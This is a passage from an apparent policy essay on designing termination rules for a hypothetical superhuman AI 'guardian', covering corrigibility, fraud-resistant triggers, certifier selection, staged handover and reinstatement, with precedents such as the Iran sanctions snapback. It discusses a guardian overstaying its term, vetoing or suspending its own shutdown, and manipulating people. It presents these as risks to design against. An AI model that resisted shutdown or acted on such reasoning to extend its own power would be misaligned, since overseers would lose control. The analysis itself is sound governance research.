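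Other designs make an agent care less about how long it runs. Thorstad discusses agents trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and objects that longer runs are often more useful. A guardian like this would not try to outstay its term, but it also wouldn't mind if the term ended twenty years early. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends AI systems that want to be shut down, and argues that the risk of them manipulating people into doing it is not so serious. It would be serious in a guardian, because a superhuman system would be helping any faction that wanted it gone.

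Much of the research on corrigibility treats shutdown as the safe outcome. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent will do no net harm if it obeys shutdown requests, makes sure people request shutdown whenever it is needed (even if they sometimes request it unnecessarily), and can always be shut down without causing harm. A guardian cannot meet the last condition until its successors are ready, because its exit before then is dangerous. Perez uses the stop button on an escalator to distinguish two failures. In the first, nobody presses it in an emergency. In the second, someone presses it without cause and the sudden halt injures riders. A false exit is a failure of the second kind, but corrigibility research has concentrated on systems that fail to stop.

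### Checking an accusation of fraud

A guardian that can report a fraud still has to convince someone, and Rost explains why people might be unable to judge what it tells them. Legitimacy, in the tradition Rost draws on, requires that citizens can follow the reasons for a decision. Accountability requires that overseers can judge performance. Non-domination, the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea, requires that people can effectively contest any power that could interfere with them, even if it never does.

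In ordinary institutions these protections can fail separately. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. All three protections depend on overseers being able to evaluate the institution, so when a guardian's abilities far exceed theirs, all three fail together. If each of three checks misses a false accusation 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. That figure could rise to 20% if the checks all depend on an understanding that people lack.

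Suppose the guardian announces that the board's certificate rests on forged results. The scientists can't follow its analysis, can't tell how reliable its earlier accusations were, and don't know whether overruling it would be disastrous. A court or a parliamentary inquiry would face the same difficulty. A faction could add to the doubt by claiming that the guardian had been tampered with. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will ever misbehave if an adversary may have altered it, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

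Rost's argument applies more strongly to the guardian's conclusions than to its evidence. The guardian might discover a forgery through reasoning that nobody can follow and still be able to point to an altered file or a payment that any competent auditor can check. But it could choose which evidence to release, and it might be able to fabricate records that no human expert could tell from real ones. Some accusations also leave nothing simple to check. If the guardian reports that a control method will fail on systems more capable than any yet built, people have little evidence except its word.

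Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems could check one another. A second system of comparable ability could also defend the trigger, though systems built by the same methods might share the same flaws.

### Four roles for the guardian

A mandate could give the guardian one of four roles when someone declares that a termination trigger has been met. The guardian could stay silent, publish evidence, suspend its termination once for a limited time, or veto it.

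A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 declared triggers are false, and that an honest guardian recognises 90 of them but wrongly suspects 45 of the 900 genuine ones. If the guardian can only publish evidence, the board accepts 45 of its correct warnings and 9 of its mistaken ones. If it can suspend the exit for six months, investigators have time to confirm 72 of the correct warnings and reject all 45 mistaken ones.

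| Role | False exits | Genuine exits blocked or delayed | Longest delay a dishonest guardian could impose alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | 100 | 0 | None |
| Publishing evidence | 55 | 9 | None |
| One suspension | 28 | 45, for six months | Six months |
| Veto | 10 | 45, until the guardian relents | Unlimited |

If the guardian is certain to be honest, the veto works best, since it prevents 18 more false exits than the suspension. But if permanent rule by the guardian would be as bad as a false exit, a roughly 2% chance that the guardian is dishonest is enough to cancel this advantage.

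**Silence** from the guardian about its own termination minimises the risk that it overstays, because it has no way to delay its exit. Silence also keeps a superhuman persuader out of a referendum on its own future, but it does nothing to prevent a false termination. A faction that manufactured the trigger would have to deceive only humans, and it could present the guardian's silence as agreement that the trigger was sound.

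**Publishing evidence** reduces false exits when people can check the guardian's findings, but it raises the risk of overstay when a mistaken or misleading report persuades them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar division between advice and decision when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but not to let it determine a sentence. Rost doubts such a division would last if the adviser were far more capable than the judge, because the judge could not form an independent opinion.

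It is possible to comply with an order while publicly disputing it. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. According to Perez, the company withdrew the models from everyone while disputing the reasons for the order, and had restored access by July 1. But Anthropic kept its staff and models throughout the dispute, whereas a guardian that stepped down before objecting might already have handed its powers to the forger.

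A faction could exploit this role by planting false clues. If the guardian published an accusation based on them and auditors disproved it, people would trust its next report less. Each report would also show plotters what the guardian can detect.

Letting the guardian suspend its termination once reduces false exits that people could prevent if they had time to investigate. It delays some genuine exits, but only up to a known limit. The guardian might also misuse the suspension to buy time when it thought people had made an unwise choice. National parliaments in the European Union can force a review of a draft law by objecting that the matter belongs at national level. Rost cites an analysis of the first successful use of this power, in 2012, which found that the parliaments had largely objected to the policy itself. A mandate could restrict suspensions to suspected fraud, but the guardian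 would usually be the best judge of what looked suspicious.

The simplest way for a faction to exploit a single suspension is to submit a crude forgery, wait for the guardian to use its suspension, and then submit a more convincing forgery. The mandate could prevent this by restoring the guardian's right to suspend whenever investigators confirm a fraud.

Provoking a mistaken suspension is harder to guard against. A laboratory with a genuine control method could plant signs of forgery around it. The guardian suspends the exit, investigators find that the method works, and the laboratory accuses the guardian of clinging to power. Suppose people are 90% sure that the guardian is honest. They think an honest guardian would wrongly suspend a genuine exit 5% of the time, and a dishonest one always would. After the mistake, their belief that it is honest falls to

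(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.31

If they knew that the planted signs would have fooled an honest guardian half the time, their belief would fall only to 0.82. Investigators would therefore have to find out who planted the signs as well as whether the method works.

**A veto** prevents the most false exits if the guardian is honest and judges well, but it does nothing to stop the guardian from staying too long. States that benefit from the guardianship could feed the guardian evidence of plots so that it blocks one exit after another. A faction with a secret override could use the veto to rule through the guardian indefinitely. People would need strong evidence that the guardian was trustworthy before giving it this power, and if they had a way to get such evidence, they might have little need for a guardian.

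The guardian's role can vary with the trigger. If its mandate ends on a fixed date, the guardian has almost nothing to judge, so letting it suspend termination even briefly would mainly weaken the safeguard against it staying too long. In a referendum, it could report false ballots without commenting on how people should vote. Its knowledge would help most when termination depends on a safety certificate, but people would also find its claims hardest to check in that case. The case is therefore strongest there for requiring the guardian to publish evidence and allowing it one short suspension that it cannot extend by itself.

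## Evidence rules and combinations of triggers

If the guardian can only publish evidence and pause its exit once, people still have to decide whether a trigger is genuine. A mandate can protect that decision with rules on what counts as evidence, who certifies the trigger and how many conditions must hold at once.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

Evidence is costly to fake when a faker has to spend much more than an honest claimant to produce it. Making applications expensive for everyone would favour fakers, because a faction that expects to rule after the guardian's exit can pay more than a laboratory that only wants its method approved. The treaty's safety board needs requirements that are expensive mainly for fakers. For example, it could require a laboratory to demonstrate its control method on AI systems that other organisations built and run. Suppose each demonstration costs an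 honest laboratory 0.2 and a faker 2, because the faker has to bribe or deceive the host. In the illustrative model of a faction's incentives, a successful exit is worth 40, so faking stops being profitable at 20 demonstrations, which would cost an honest laboratory 4.

This rule protects against forged test reports, but it also lets rich rivals demand more demonstrations than an honest laboratory can afford and present each demand as caution.

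The board could also require several independent sources to agree, such as test results, intelligence on hidden projects and testimony from laboratory staff. A faction that corrupted only one source could not trigger an exit that way. But a missing report or false alarm from any one source could block a genuine exit. Even if everyone is honest, five sources that each confirm a genuine method 95% of the time will all confirm it only 77% of the time.

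Staff testimony is useful because a developer cannot easily control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. It notes that states could also pay whistleblowers, but that this might look like paying citizens to defect. Rewards could also attract invented accusations, including some from people a rival had sent.

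Keeping the tests secret until the last moment makes it harder for a firm to prepare for them. A faker who has prepared for 900 of 1,000 possible tests has about a 12% chance of being prepared for all 20 that the board draws at random. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an international technical body would run evaluations itself, at its own facilities or in monitored computing centres, so developers would not choose the tests.

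Keeping the tests secret makes a leak more valuable, because the claimant who received it would have an advantage over honest competitors. It also lets a hostile board wait until it has seen a genuine method and then choose the tests that method is most likely to fail. Giving the full list to an outside keeper before anyone submits a method could prevent this, but a faction could then bribe the keeper.

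Paid adversarial review means hiring outside experts to break a proposed method and giving a bounty to any team that succeeds. It can expose a method that satisfies only the written criteria. If each of five teams has a 60% chance of finding a real flaw, the chance that all five miss it is about 1%, and a faction that wanted to hide the flaw would have to pay every team that found it more than the bounty. But the bounty also rewards reviewers for reporting flaws that do not exist. If each team has a 5% chance of convincing the board of an imaginary flaw, five teams will block a genuine method 23% of the time. A rival could raise that figure by sponsoring another team.

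A mandate could also require the condition to have a genuine cause, as ISDA did for missed debt payments. Five years without a serious accident would then count only if the control method had prevented accidents, not if dangerous groups had been waiting. The board could check by running the same AI system with and without the method. If the system behaves equally well both times, its good behaviour is no evidence that the method works. But this comparison needs an AI system that is dangerous without the method, and the guardian might forbid anyone to build one.

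A rule about causes lets opponents of an exit argue for years, since most good results have several causes. The rule should at least ignore motives, because refusing to certify a working method over the motives behind it would make the guardian overstay.

### Choosing the certifiers

A faction that knows who sits on the nine-member board has years to befriend, fund or threaten five of them. Choosing the members late, by lot from a large pool, removes that time. If a faction secretly controlled 60 of 300 qualified scientists, it would have about a 2% chance of getting at least five of them onto the board. For an even chance, it would need to control about half the pool, and any of those 150 people might expose it.

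The faction would then have a reason to corrupt the pool. Whoever decides which scientists qualify can fill the pool with allies, much as Indonesia appointed the councils that voted in 1969. Scientists who join the board a month before its decision may also know too little to question the staff who brief them.

Requiring seven of the board's nine votes instead of five would cut the faction's chance of forcing through a false certificate from about 2% to about 1 in 4,000. But three members could then block a genuine certificate, and the faction has a 26% chance of controlling at least three seats.

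In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) explains that Rome sometimes drew lots to decide which of its two consuls would name a dictator, and that the consul could not name himself. Consuls therefore had good reason to resist declaring an emergency unless it was necessary.

Ackerman's proposal for modern legislatures relies on rival interests. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the committees that oversee emergency powers, and the government would have to give those committees every document. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the majority would pick the one it found least offensive. Under the forty-state treaty, the states that want to keep the guardian could nominate three candidates to chair the board, and the states that want to remove it could choose one. Neither side could easily install a loyalist, but either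 could stall by refusing to take part.

### Combining three conditions

Under the treaty, any one of the three clauses is enough to end the guardian's authority, so a faction can target the weakest. A mandate could instead require more than one. Suppose there are three conditions, a faction can fake each with probability 0.1, certifiers recognise each genuine one with probability 0.9, and the results are independent.

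If any one condition is enough, a false exit occurs unless all three fakes fail, so its probability is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

If all three are necessary, every fake has to succeed:

0.1³ = 0.001

If two of the three are enough, either exactly two fakes succeed, which can happen in three ways, or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The same formulas, with 0.9 and 0.1 exchanged, give the chance of a correct exit when all three conditions are genuine.

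| Rule | False exits | Correct exits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single condition | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three conditions allows fewer false exits and blocks fewer genuine ones than relying on a single condition. Requiring all three prevents another 2.7 percentage points of false exits but blocks another 24.3 points of genuine ones. If false and genuine declarations are equally common, requiring all three is better than requiring two when a false exit is more than nine times as bad as a blocked genuine one.

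Repeated attempts also favour the stricter rule. A faction that tried once a year for thirty years would have a 57% chance of at least one false exit if two of the three conditions were enough, but only a 3% chance if all three were required. Honest claimants can also retry, and if the certifiers' mistakes are independent from year to year, a genuine exit that needs all three conditions has a 93% chance of succeeding within two attempts. But a rival who deliberately blocks one condition can block it again every year.

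This arithmetic does not apply to a date, because nobody can fake one. If the treaty required two of its three clauses, an exit before year thirty would need both the safety certificate and the vote, and the chance of faking both would be 1%. From the first day of year thirty-one, the date clause would be met, so either the certificate or the vote would be enough. The chance of a false exit would then rise to 19%, and a faction could wait until that day to attempt one.

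### When one actor controls the information

These figures hold only if faking one condition does not make it easier to fake another. Suppose scientists, voters and governments all learn about a control method from test reports written by one firm. A single forgery could then satisfy every condition. If the forgery has a 10% chance of success, the chance of a false exit is also 10% under every rule in the table. That is a hundred times the earlier figure for the rule that requires all three conditions.

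Even a small chance of such control can outweigh everything else. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one actor controls the shared channel, and that this actor can fake all three conditions with probability 0.9. Otherwise the conditions are independent, as before. The chance of a false exit when all three are necessary is then

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0909

That is about 9%, and almost all of it comes from the shared channel. A fourth condition that relied on the same reports would hardly reduce it. The actor could also stop a genuine exit by making every condition look false.

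Certifiers can lose their independence even if nobody attacks them. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) draws on Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions to criticise Ackerman's proposals. People may suppress their own views when many others seem to disagree, because they doubt their information or want to protect their reputations. Groups that largely agree also tend to adopt more extreme versions of their shared position. Tribe and Gudridge were writing about legislators, but scientists who learned the result of a referendum before they voted might also suppress their own views and follow it.

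Sealed votes on the same day would reduce this influence, but they would not help if everyone had read the same false report. The designers of a mandate would also have to trace each condition back to the documents and instruments behind it, because two conditions that one forged document could satisfy provide little more protection than one. Similarly, checks on a guardian fail together when they all depend on an understanding that people lack.

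### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. It does not involve a guardian, but the ban would be lifted only if two conditions were both met. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives these as wide agreement among scientists that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". With the same invented probabilities, a rule like this would produce a false exit 1% of the time and a correct one 81% of the time.

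The Statement does not specify who would certify that either condition had been met. This is reasonable for a short public declaration. Its organisers, quoted in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, aim to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. But if a guardian's mandate used the same words, someone would have to decide what they meant.

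To certify a scientific consensus, someone would need a list of scientists and a threshold for agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their treaty would restrict. If consensus meant agreement among 90% of 10,000 specialists, a company that employed 1,001 of them could block it by pressing them all to dissent. A company that wanted the ban lifted could argue for counting only people with experience of the newest AI systems, many of whom would be its employees.

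Public buy-in could mean an opinion poll, votes in national parliaments or a referendum. Zvi reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. That is evidence of support for a ban, but finding out whether people wanted to lift one would require a different question. Because polls are cheap, a faction could commission several and publish only the most favourable. It could also run a poll just after an AI persuasion campaign, before the effect wore off.

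The two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, are unlikely to be independent. Most people cannot evaluate a control method themselves, so their support would probably depend on hearing that scientists agreed. A faction that faked the consensus might gain the public's support without further deception.

### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft agreement would ban large AI training runs and restrict some AI research until development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. In a 2026 conference version, they present the agreement as what the Statement's ban could look like in practice. They leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate but suggest four. Their list does not include certifiers, so the table adds possible ones, along with ways a faction might attack each condition.

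| Condition | Possible certifier | Likely attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A years-long record of solving alignment problems | The agreement's technical body | Filling the record with easy problems |
| An established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work | A survey or panel of specialists | Choosing who counts as a specialist |
| Strong controls on misuse and proliferation | Inspectors and intelligence services | Lying low until the halt ends |
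| A cautious, globally monitored AI project | The agreement's governing council | Setting up a project that one state secretly controls |

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and international stability. The list does not include public support, which is half of the Statement's test.

Two governments would make the final decision, whatever the certifiers concluded. The agreement has unlimited duration, and its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can amend it by consensus. Together they could therefore end the halt before any of the conditions were met, and either one alone could prolong it after all of them were. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. A larger council would make collusion harder but deadlock more likely. If each member has an independent 10% chance of blocking a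 genuine exit, a council of two approves it 81% of the time and a council of five 59%.

The technical body would rely mainly on member states for intelligence about secret projects. The United States and China would also verify compliance separately, so neither would have to trust the other's account. Separate verification would not protect other countries if both wanted the halt to end.

A faction might get what it wants without ending the halt. The technical body can approve exceptions for activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these exceptions can allow training runs above the usual limit of 10²⁴ operations. An exception doesn't need the council members' votes, though either member can veto it. A state that could not get the halt lifted might try to have a dangerous project approved as medical research. Another part of the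 draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to give written approval for training runs above 10²² operations. If that rule also covered exceptions, it would make such a project harder to disguise.

Scher and colleagues point out that the halt could also end if leaders feared a secret project enough to consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In that case, faking danger would end the halt instead of prolonging it. Forged evidence of a hidden project could similarly persuade voters that a guardian was failing and that their own country should start building superintelligence.

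### Ackerman's escalating majorities

The treaty's vote clause keeps the guardian in office unless two thirds of voters dismiss it. Under Ackerman's scheme, by contrast, emergency powers lapse unless enough legislators vote to keep them. He designed it for democracies that suffer terrorist attacks, where he feared governments would make temporary powers permanent. A president or prime minister could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. After that, each extension would need more support. A review of Ackerman's later book in The New York Review of Books traces the idea to South Africa's constitution, which requires a 60% majority to sustain emergency powers.

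The last column of the table applies his percentages to a hypothetical popular vote in which 900 of 1,000 real voters want to renew a guardian's authority. It shows how many fake opponents a faction would need to block the renewal.

| Period under Ackerman's scheme | Support required | Fabricated opponents needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two or three months | Simple majority | 800 |
| Next two months | 60% | 501 |
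| Next two months | 70% | 286 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 126 |

Ackerman argued that frequent votes make people ask whether the emergency is still real. He expected the 80% requirement to end almost every emergency, because modern societies are too divided to sustain such majorities unless attacks continue. Small parties could stop a government from using an emergency to win elections. The government would also use its powers more cautiously if it knew it would soon need its opponents' votes.

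A guardian's mandate could use the same steps at longer intervals, such as every five years. This would strongly protect against overstay, because a rival that faked danger to keep the guardian would have to convince a larger share of voters each time. But it would also make a false exit easier. At the 80% step, a faction needs less than a sixth as many fabricated opponents as at the first step. If the forty states had one vote each, nine of them could end the guardianship at the 80% step.

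Cole (2004) objected that 21% of legislators could end emergency powers even if the other 79% believed the danger continued. That minority might be in denial, an irrational response to threats that Cole considered as powerful as panic. He also doubted that emergencies are usually short, since the United Kingdom's struggle with the Irish Republican Army kept it in a state of emergency for thirty years. This objection is stronger for a guardianship, which might need to last for decades. If a guardian prevented every disaster, voters would also see little reason to renew it.

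Cole pointed out that legislatures neglect their duty to review emergencies. A 1976 law requires the US Congress to consider every declared emergency every six months, but by 2004 Congress had never done so. An emergency stays in force under that law even if Congress misses the review. Ackerman's scheme would instead end the emergency if the legislature missed a vote, so a faction could remove a guardian under the same rule just by preventing the vote.

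Officials might also avoid the escalator. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a new power to detain foreign nationals, subject to court review and other limits. Cole found that the Attorney General had never used it, although the government had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals under older laws. States that wanted to keep a guardian after its mandate lapsed could similarly hire it under separate contracts.

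Tribe and Gudridge worried that repeated votes with rising thresholds would polarise legislators instead of making them deliberate, though they accepted that nobody could know this in advance. By their account, Ackerman replied in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that they were relying on ideas better suited to the study of juries. Vermeule, in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), objected more broadly that Ackerman's diagnosis of the problem rules out his own remedy. A similar objection applies to guardians, because if factions can corrupt votes, requiring a vote every few years gives them more opportunities to do so.

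After an emergency lapsed, Ackerman would lower the majority needed to declare a new one in the same steps, from 80% back to a simple majority. Applied to a guardian, this rule would make it hardest to bring the guardian back just after a false exit, when people would need it most.

### The cost of each added safeguard

Vermeule argues in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that constitutional precautions can defeat themselves when their designers neglect trade-offs between risks. Safeguards against a false exit can fail this way because most require the agreement of a person or body that can refuse to give it.

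Suppose that each safeguard stops half of the false declarations that reach it and a tenth of the genuine ones. The first safeguard stops 50% of all false declarations and 10% of all genuine ones. The sixth stops only another 1.6% of all false declarations and another 5.9% of all genuine ones. After all six, 1.6% of false declarations and 53% of genuine ones succeed.

If false and genuine declarations are equally common, and a false exit is 99 times as bad as a blocked genuine one, the best number of safeguards is eleven. Only 31% of genuine declarations would then succeed. An honest laboratory would need about three attempts on average if the mistakes were independent. But a rival that controlled one safeguard could block every attempt, and without a final date in the mandate, the guardian might never leave.

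## Staged handover, reinstatement and limits on who can profit

Rules on evidence and certifiers make a trigger harder to engineer. Other safeguards can still work after a faction has engineered one, because they reduce what the faction gains when the guardian leaves.

### Handing over power in stages

The invented treaty gives the guardian twelve months to pass all its powers to the joint inspectorate. In a staged handover, the powers would pass one at a time, each subject to its own conditions.

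| Stage | What the inspectorate receives | What the guardian keeps | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance | Access to computing centres and their records | Its own inspections and all its other powers | Inspectors find the projects that the guardian finds |
| Force | The power to shut down forbidden projects | The power to correct wrong decisions | Inspectors treat all states' projects alike |
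| Control of AI development | The power to decide how capable an AI system anyone may build | Nothing, unless the mandate allows reinstatement | None |

Surveillance can pass to the inspectors first because the guardian can continue its own inspections and will find any forbidden project they miss. A leak is harder to repair, since an inspector who copies a rival's designs for their own government cannot undo the leak. The inspectors should therefore see only what they need to check that a project is legal.

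The inspectorate should receive the power to use force only after it has surveillance powers, because inspectors who could not examine a project themselves would have to rely on someone else's account when closing it. During this stage, the guardian could reopen a project that the inspectorate had closed unfairly, or close one that the inspectorate had allowed to continue.

The guardian should hand over control of AI development last, because once someone builds a more capable system, the guardian may be unable to take back any of its powers. Whoever holds force can overrule everyone else, which is a reason to hand over force last instead. But the guardian's force might be of little use against a more capable system, so the guardian should keep some in reserve until the final transfer and not rely on it afterwards.

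Stages give people time to discover a fraud before the irreversible step. Suppose a whistleblower or a repeated test has a 30% chance each year of exposing a forged safety certificate. Then 70% of forgeries would go undetected if control of AI development passes one year after the certificate, but only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, if it passes after five years. In the illustrative model of a faction's incentives, the five-year delay would reduce the chance of success from 0.2 to about 0.03 and the expected gain from 8 to about 1.3, well below what the faction would give up by trying. However, when the certificate is genuine, the guardian would stay several years too long. A rival that benefits from the guardian could prolong the overstay by manufacturing an incident at each stage.

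### The patient faction

Completing a stage of the handover provides almost no evidence that the successors are trustworthy if a patient faction could be behaving well only until the handover is over. The Taliban seem to have done this by staying calm until NATO's troops left.

Suppose that misusing surveillance is worth 2 to a faction, misusing force is worth 10 and misusing control of AI development is worth 40. If anyone catches it at an early stage, the handover stops. Let *r* be the chance that a faction that behaves well now will still be in a position to act at the next stage. At the force stage, it waits if

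40*r* > 10

or whenever *r* is more than 0.25. If *r* is 0.9, waiting is worth 36, so the faction behaves perfectly until the guardian can no longer respond.

A spotless record could even count slightly against the successors. Suppose that honest officials get through the early stages without a serious mistake 95% of the time, and that a faction is careful enough to do so 99% of the time. Someone who initially thought the successors were 50% likely to be honest should lower that to about 49% after seeing a spotless record.

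The early stages can reveal something about a patient faction only if misconduct at one of them benefits it more than waiting. One way to achieve this is to reduce *r*. If the mandate required most senior inspectors to be replaced between stages, the faction might have only a 20% chance of keeping its posts. Waiting would then be worth 8, so the faction would do better to misuse force at the early stage, while the guardian could still undo the damage. Replacing inspectors would not work against a state that chose the replacements, and it would remove experienced people just before the most dangerous transfer.

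The mandate could instead give the inspectorate more power early on, so that misusing it would be more tempting. But misuse would then do real harm, which the guardian would have to be able to repair. A staged handover is better at catching incompetence than deliberate misuse, since an incompetent inspectorate fails whether or not anyone is waiting for more power before misusing it.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

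Discovering a fraud between stages helps only if people can reverse the exit. Reinstatement means returning some or all of the guardian's powers after an exit turns out to have been false. The closest precedent is a clause in UN Security Council Resolution 2231, under which sanctions on Iran came back in September 2025.

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Resolution 2231 put the relief into effect. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains that the remaining restrictions would expire in steps until "termination day" on October 18, 2025, when the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme.

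The negotiators had to decide what would happen if Iran broke the agreement in the meantime. New sanctions would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members could veto them. The resolution therefore let a state in the agreement notify the Council of "significant non-performance", which gave the Council thirty days to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Unless that motion passed, the old sanctions would "snap back" automatically, so a veto would restore them instead of blocking them.

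In *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, Galbraith (2015) divided clauses of this kind into an activator, a standard and a delay. In Resolution 2231, the activator was any one state in the agreement, the standard was that state's own belief that another had seriously failed to comply, and the delay was thirty days. Galbraith thought this combination gave enough protection against arbitrary use to be lawful, "though with little room to spare". She also expected states to use such powers rarely, because acting alone is politically damaging and a state can gain influence just by threatening to act.

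The United States tried first, in 2020, claiming the right to restore the sanctions although it had left the agreement in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the remaining parties and the Council's president denied that it still had this right. When Washington declared the sanctions restored, the Secretary-General cited the uncertainty, and most of the Council treated the attempt as void.

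By August 2025, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, against an agreed limit of 3.67%, and its stockpile was more than forty times the permitted size. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June, and Iran had stopped cooperating with inspectors. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to extend the resolution if Iran restored access, accounted for its stockpile and resumed talks with the United States. They then notified the Council on August 28, so the thirty days would end before Russia, an ally of Iran, took over the Council's presidency in October, and before the right expired on termination day.

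On September 19, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) describes as an attempt to give diplomacy more time. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* dates the return of the sanctions to September 28.

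### The dispute over whether they had returned

Iran, China and Russia denied that anything had returned. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) collects their arguments, which mostly concern whether the Europeans had the right to use the clause. Iran argued that the three European countries had lost that right by breaking their own commitments. Russia added that they had never properly completed the agreement's procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020 and had followed the resolution "to the letter".

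In an October 2025 letter, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Europeans' action "a clear abuse of process". On October 18, Iran, China and Russia announced that the whole resolution had ended on schedule. The Europeans maintained that the old sanctions resolutions were back in force, and the later resolution had named no judge to decide between the two sides.

The dispute then weakened enforcement. The old sanctions had a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the committee was still inactive in September 2026. The panel had no members, because appointing them required consensus. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's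 mandate on September 17, although eleven Security Council members voted for it. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quoted Russia's argument that the Council had finished with the subject eleven months earlier.

The steps that the clause made automatic happened on time, despite the objections of two permanent members, but every step that needed a new decision failed. Governments that accept the sanctions can still apply them, but for a year the Council had no investigators of its own to report on those that did not.

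### Bringing a guardian back

A false exit would be harder to reverse than sanctions relief. Together with the United States, the states that restored the sanctions were much stronger than Iran, but a faction that had engineered a guardian's exit might by then be stronger than everyone who wanted the guardian back.

Reinstatement therefore needs an enforcer that survives the exit. Somebody has to preserve the guardian, its computing centres and enough of its equipment for it to act. Reinstatement also fails if anyone has built a system the guardian cannot overcome. A legal right to recall the guardian could last for decades, but it might be useless within months of someone building the first more capable system. A staged handover helps because the guardian is still running between stages.

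The threshold for using the clause has to be low, because the faction may already control some of the votes. If recalling the guardian took a two-thirds majority of the forty states, or 27 votes, a faction with 14 allies could block it. If the mandate instead copied Resolution 2231, a few states could start the process, and the guardian would return unless 27 states voted to keep it out of office, so the faction would need 27 allies instead of 14. The inspectors' appointments and budget would also have to return automatically, or the faction could block those, as Russia and China blocked the panel.

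People also have to agree in advance who will judge whether the exit was false. The mandate could name the states entitled to start the process, list what would disqualify a state, and appoint a court to settle any dispute within a few weeks. If the guardian stayed away until the court ruled, the faction could use those weeks to train a more capable system. If it returned at once with full powers, an unfounded complaint would be enough to bring it back. The mandate could instead let the guardian return at once with only the power to freeze the largest training runs until the court ruled.

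### Reinstatement as a way to seize power

A low threshold makes it easier to bring the guardian back for bad reasons. A state that did well under the guardianship could plant evidence that an honest certificate was forged. A group with a secret override could recall the guardian to rule through it. Iran, China and Russia regard the events of 2025 as a similar abuse, although international inspectors had confirmed that Iran was exceeding its limits.

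If any one of forty states could recall the guardian, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so in bad faith in a given year, the chance of at least one such recall that year would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If a recall required five states, the chance would be about 0.1%. But five allies would not act independently, so a bloc could meet the requirement by agreement. Galbraith supported the low threshold for Iran because there would have been no deal without it, but she recommended higher thresholds in most other cases.

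A state could also profit just by threatening to recall the guardian unless the inspectorate approved its projects. The inspectorate might give in to avoid a crisis. The risk would be smaller if a state that made an unfounded complaint lost the right to make another.

The mandate should also limit the term and powers of a reinstated guardian. A faction would gain less from bringing a guardian back for six months, with only the powers needed to investigate and contain the fraud, than from bringing it back for another thirty years. The right of recall should itself expire, because otherwise the successors would govern indefinitely under threat of replacement. But a faction could also wait for that right to expire. The Europeans acted seven weeks before their right to restore sanctions on Iran ran out, and after that date Iran's supporters would have had no need to contest its use.

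### Sharing access and capping computing power

Since reinstatement may fail, a mandate could also change who holds power before the guardian leaves, for example by spreading chips and AI systems among rivals. These would stay spread unless someone took them back, whereas rules for afterwards would depend on restraint that rivals cannot reliably promise once nobody is there to enforce it.

The mandate could require the owners of the most advanced permitted AI systems to share them with several independent institutions at least a year before the exit, so that the guardian would still be in office if somebody misused them. In its report on coups, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. With three equal suppliers, a firm that had built secret loyalties into its systems would control only a third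 of the army. That could still be enough if the rest stood aside, so the other suppliers would have to build systems that actively resist a coup.

The guardian's exit could be conditional on nobody owning more than, say, 15% of the world's computing power on the day it leaves. Compliance would be harder to fake than a safety test because the guardian already inspects every large centre, although an owner could hide its share behind allies and shell companies. Someone who wanted the guardian to stay could also block its exit by buying 16% and refusing to sell. The guardian should therefore be able to switch off any computing power above the cap and leave on time.

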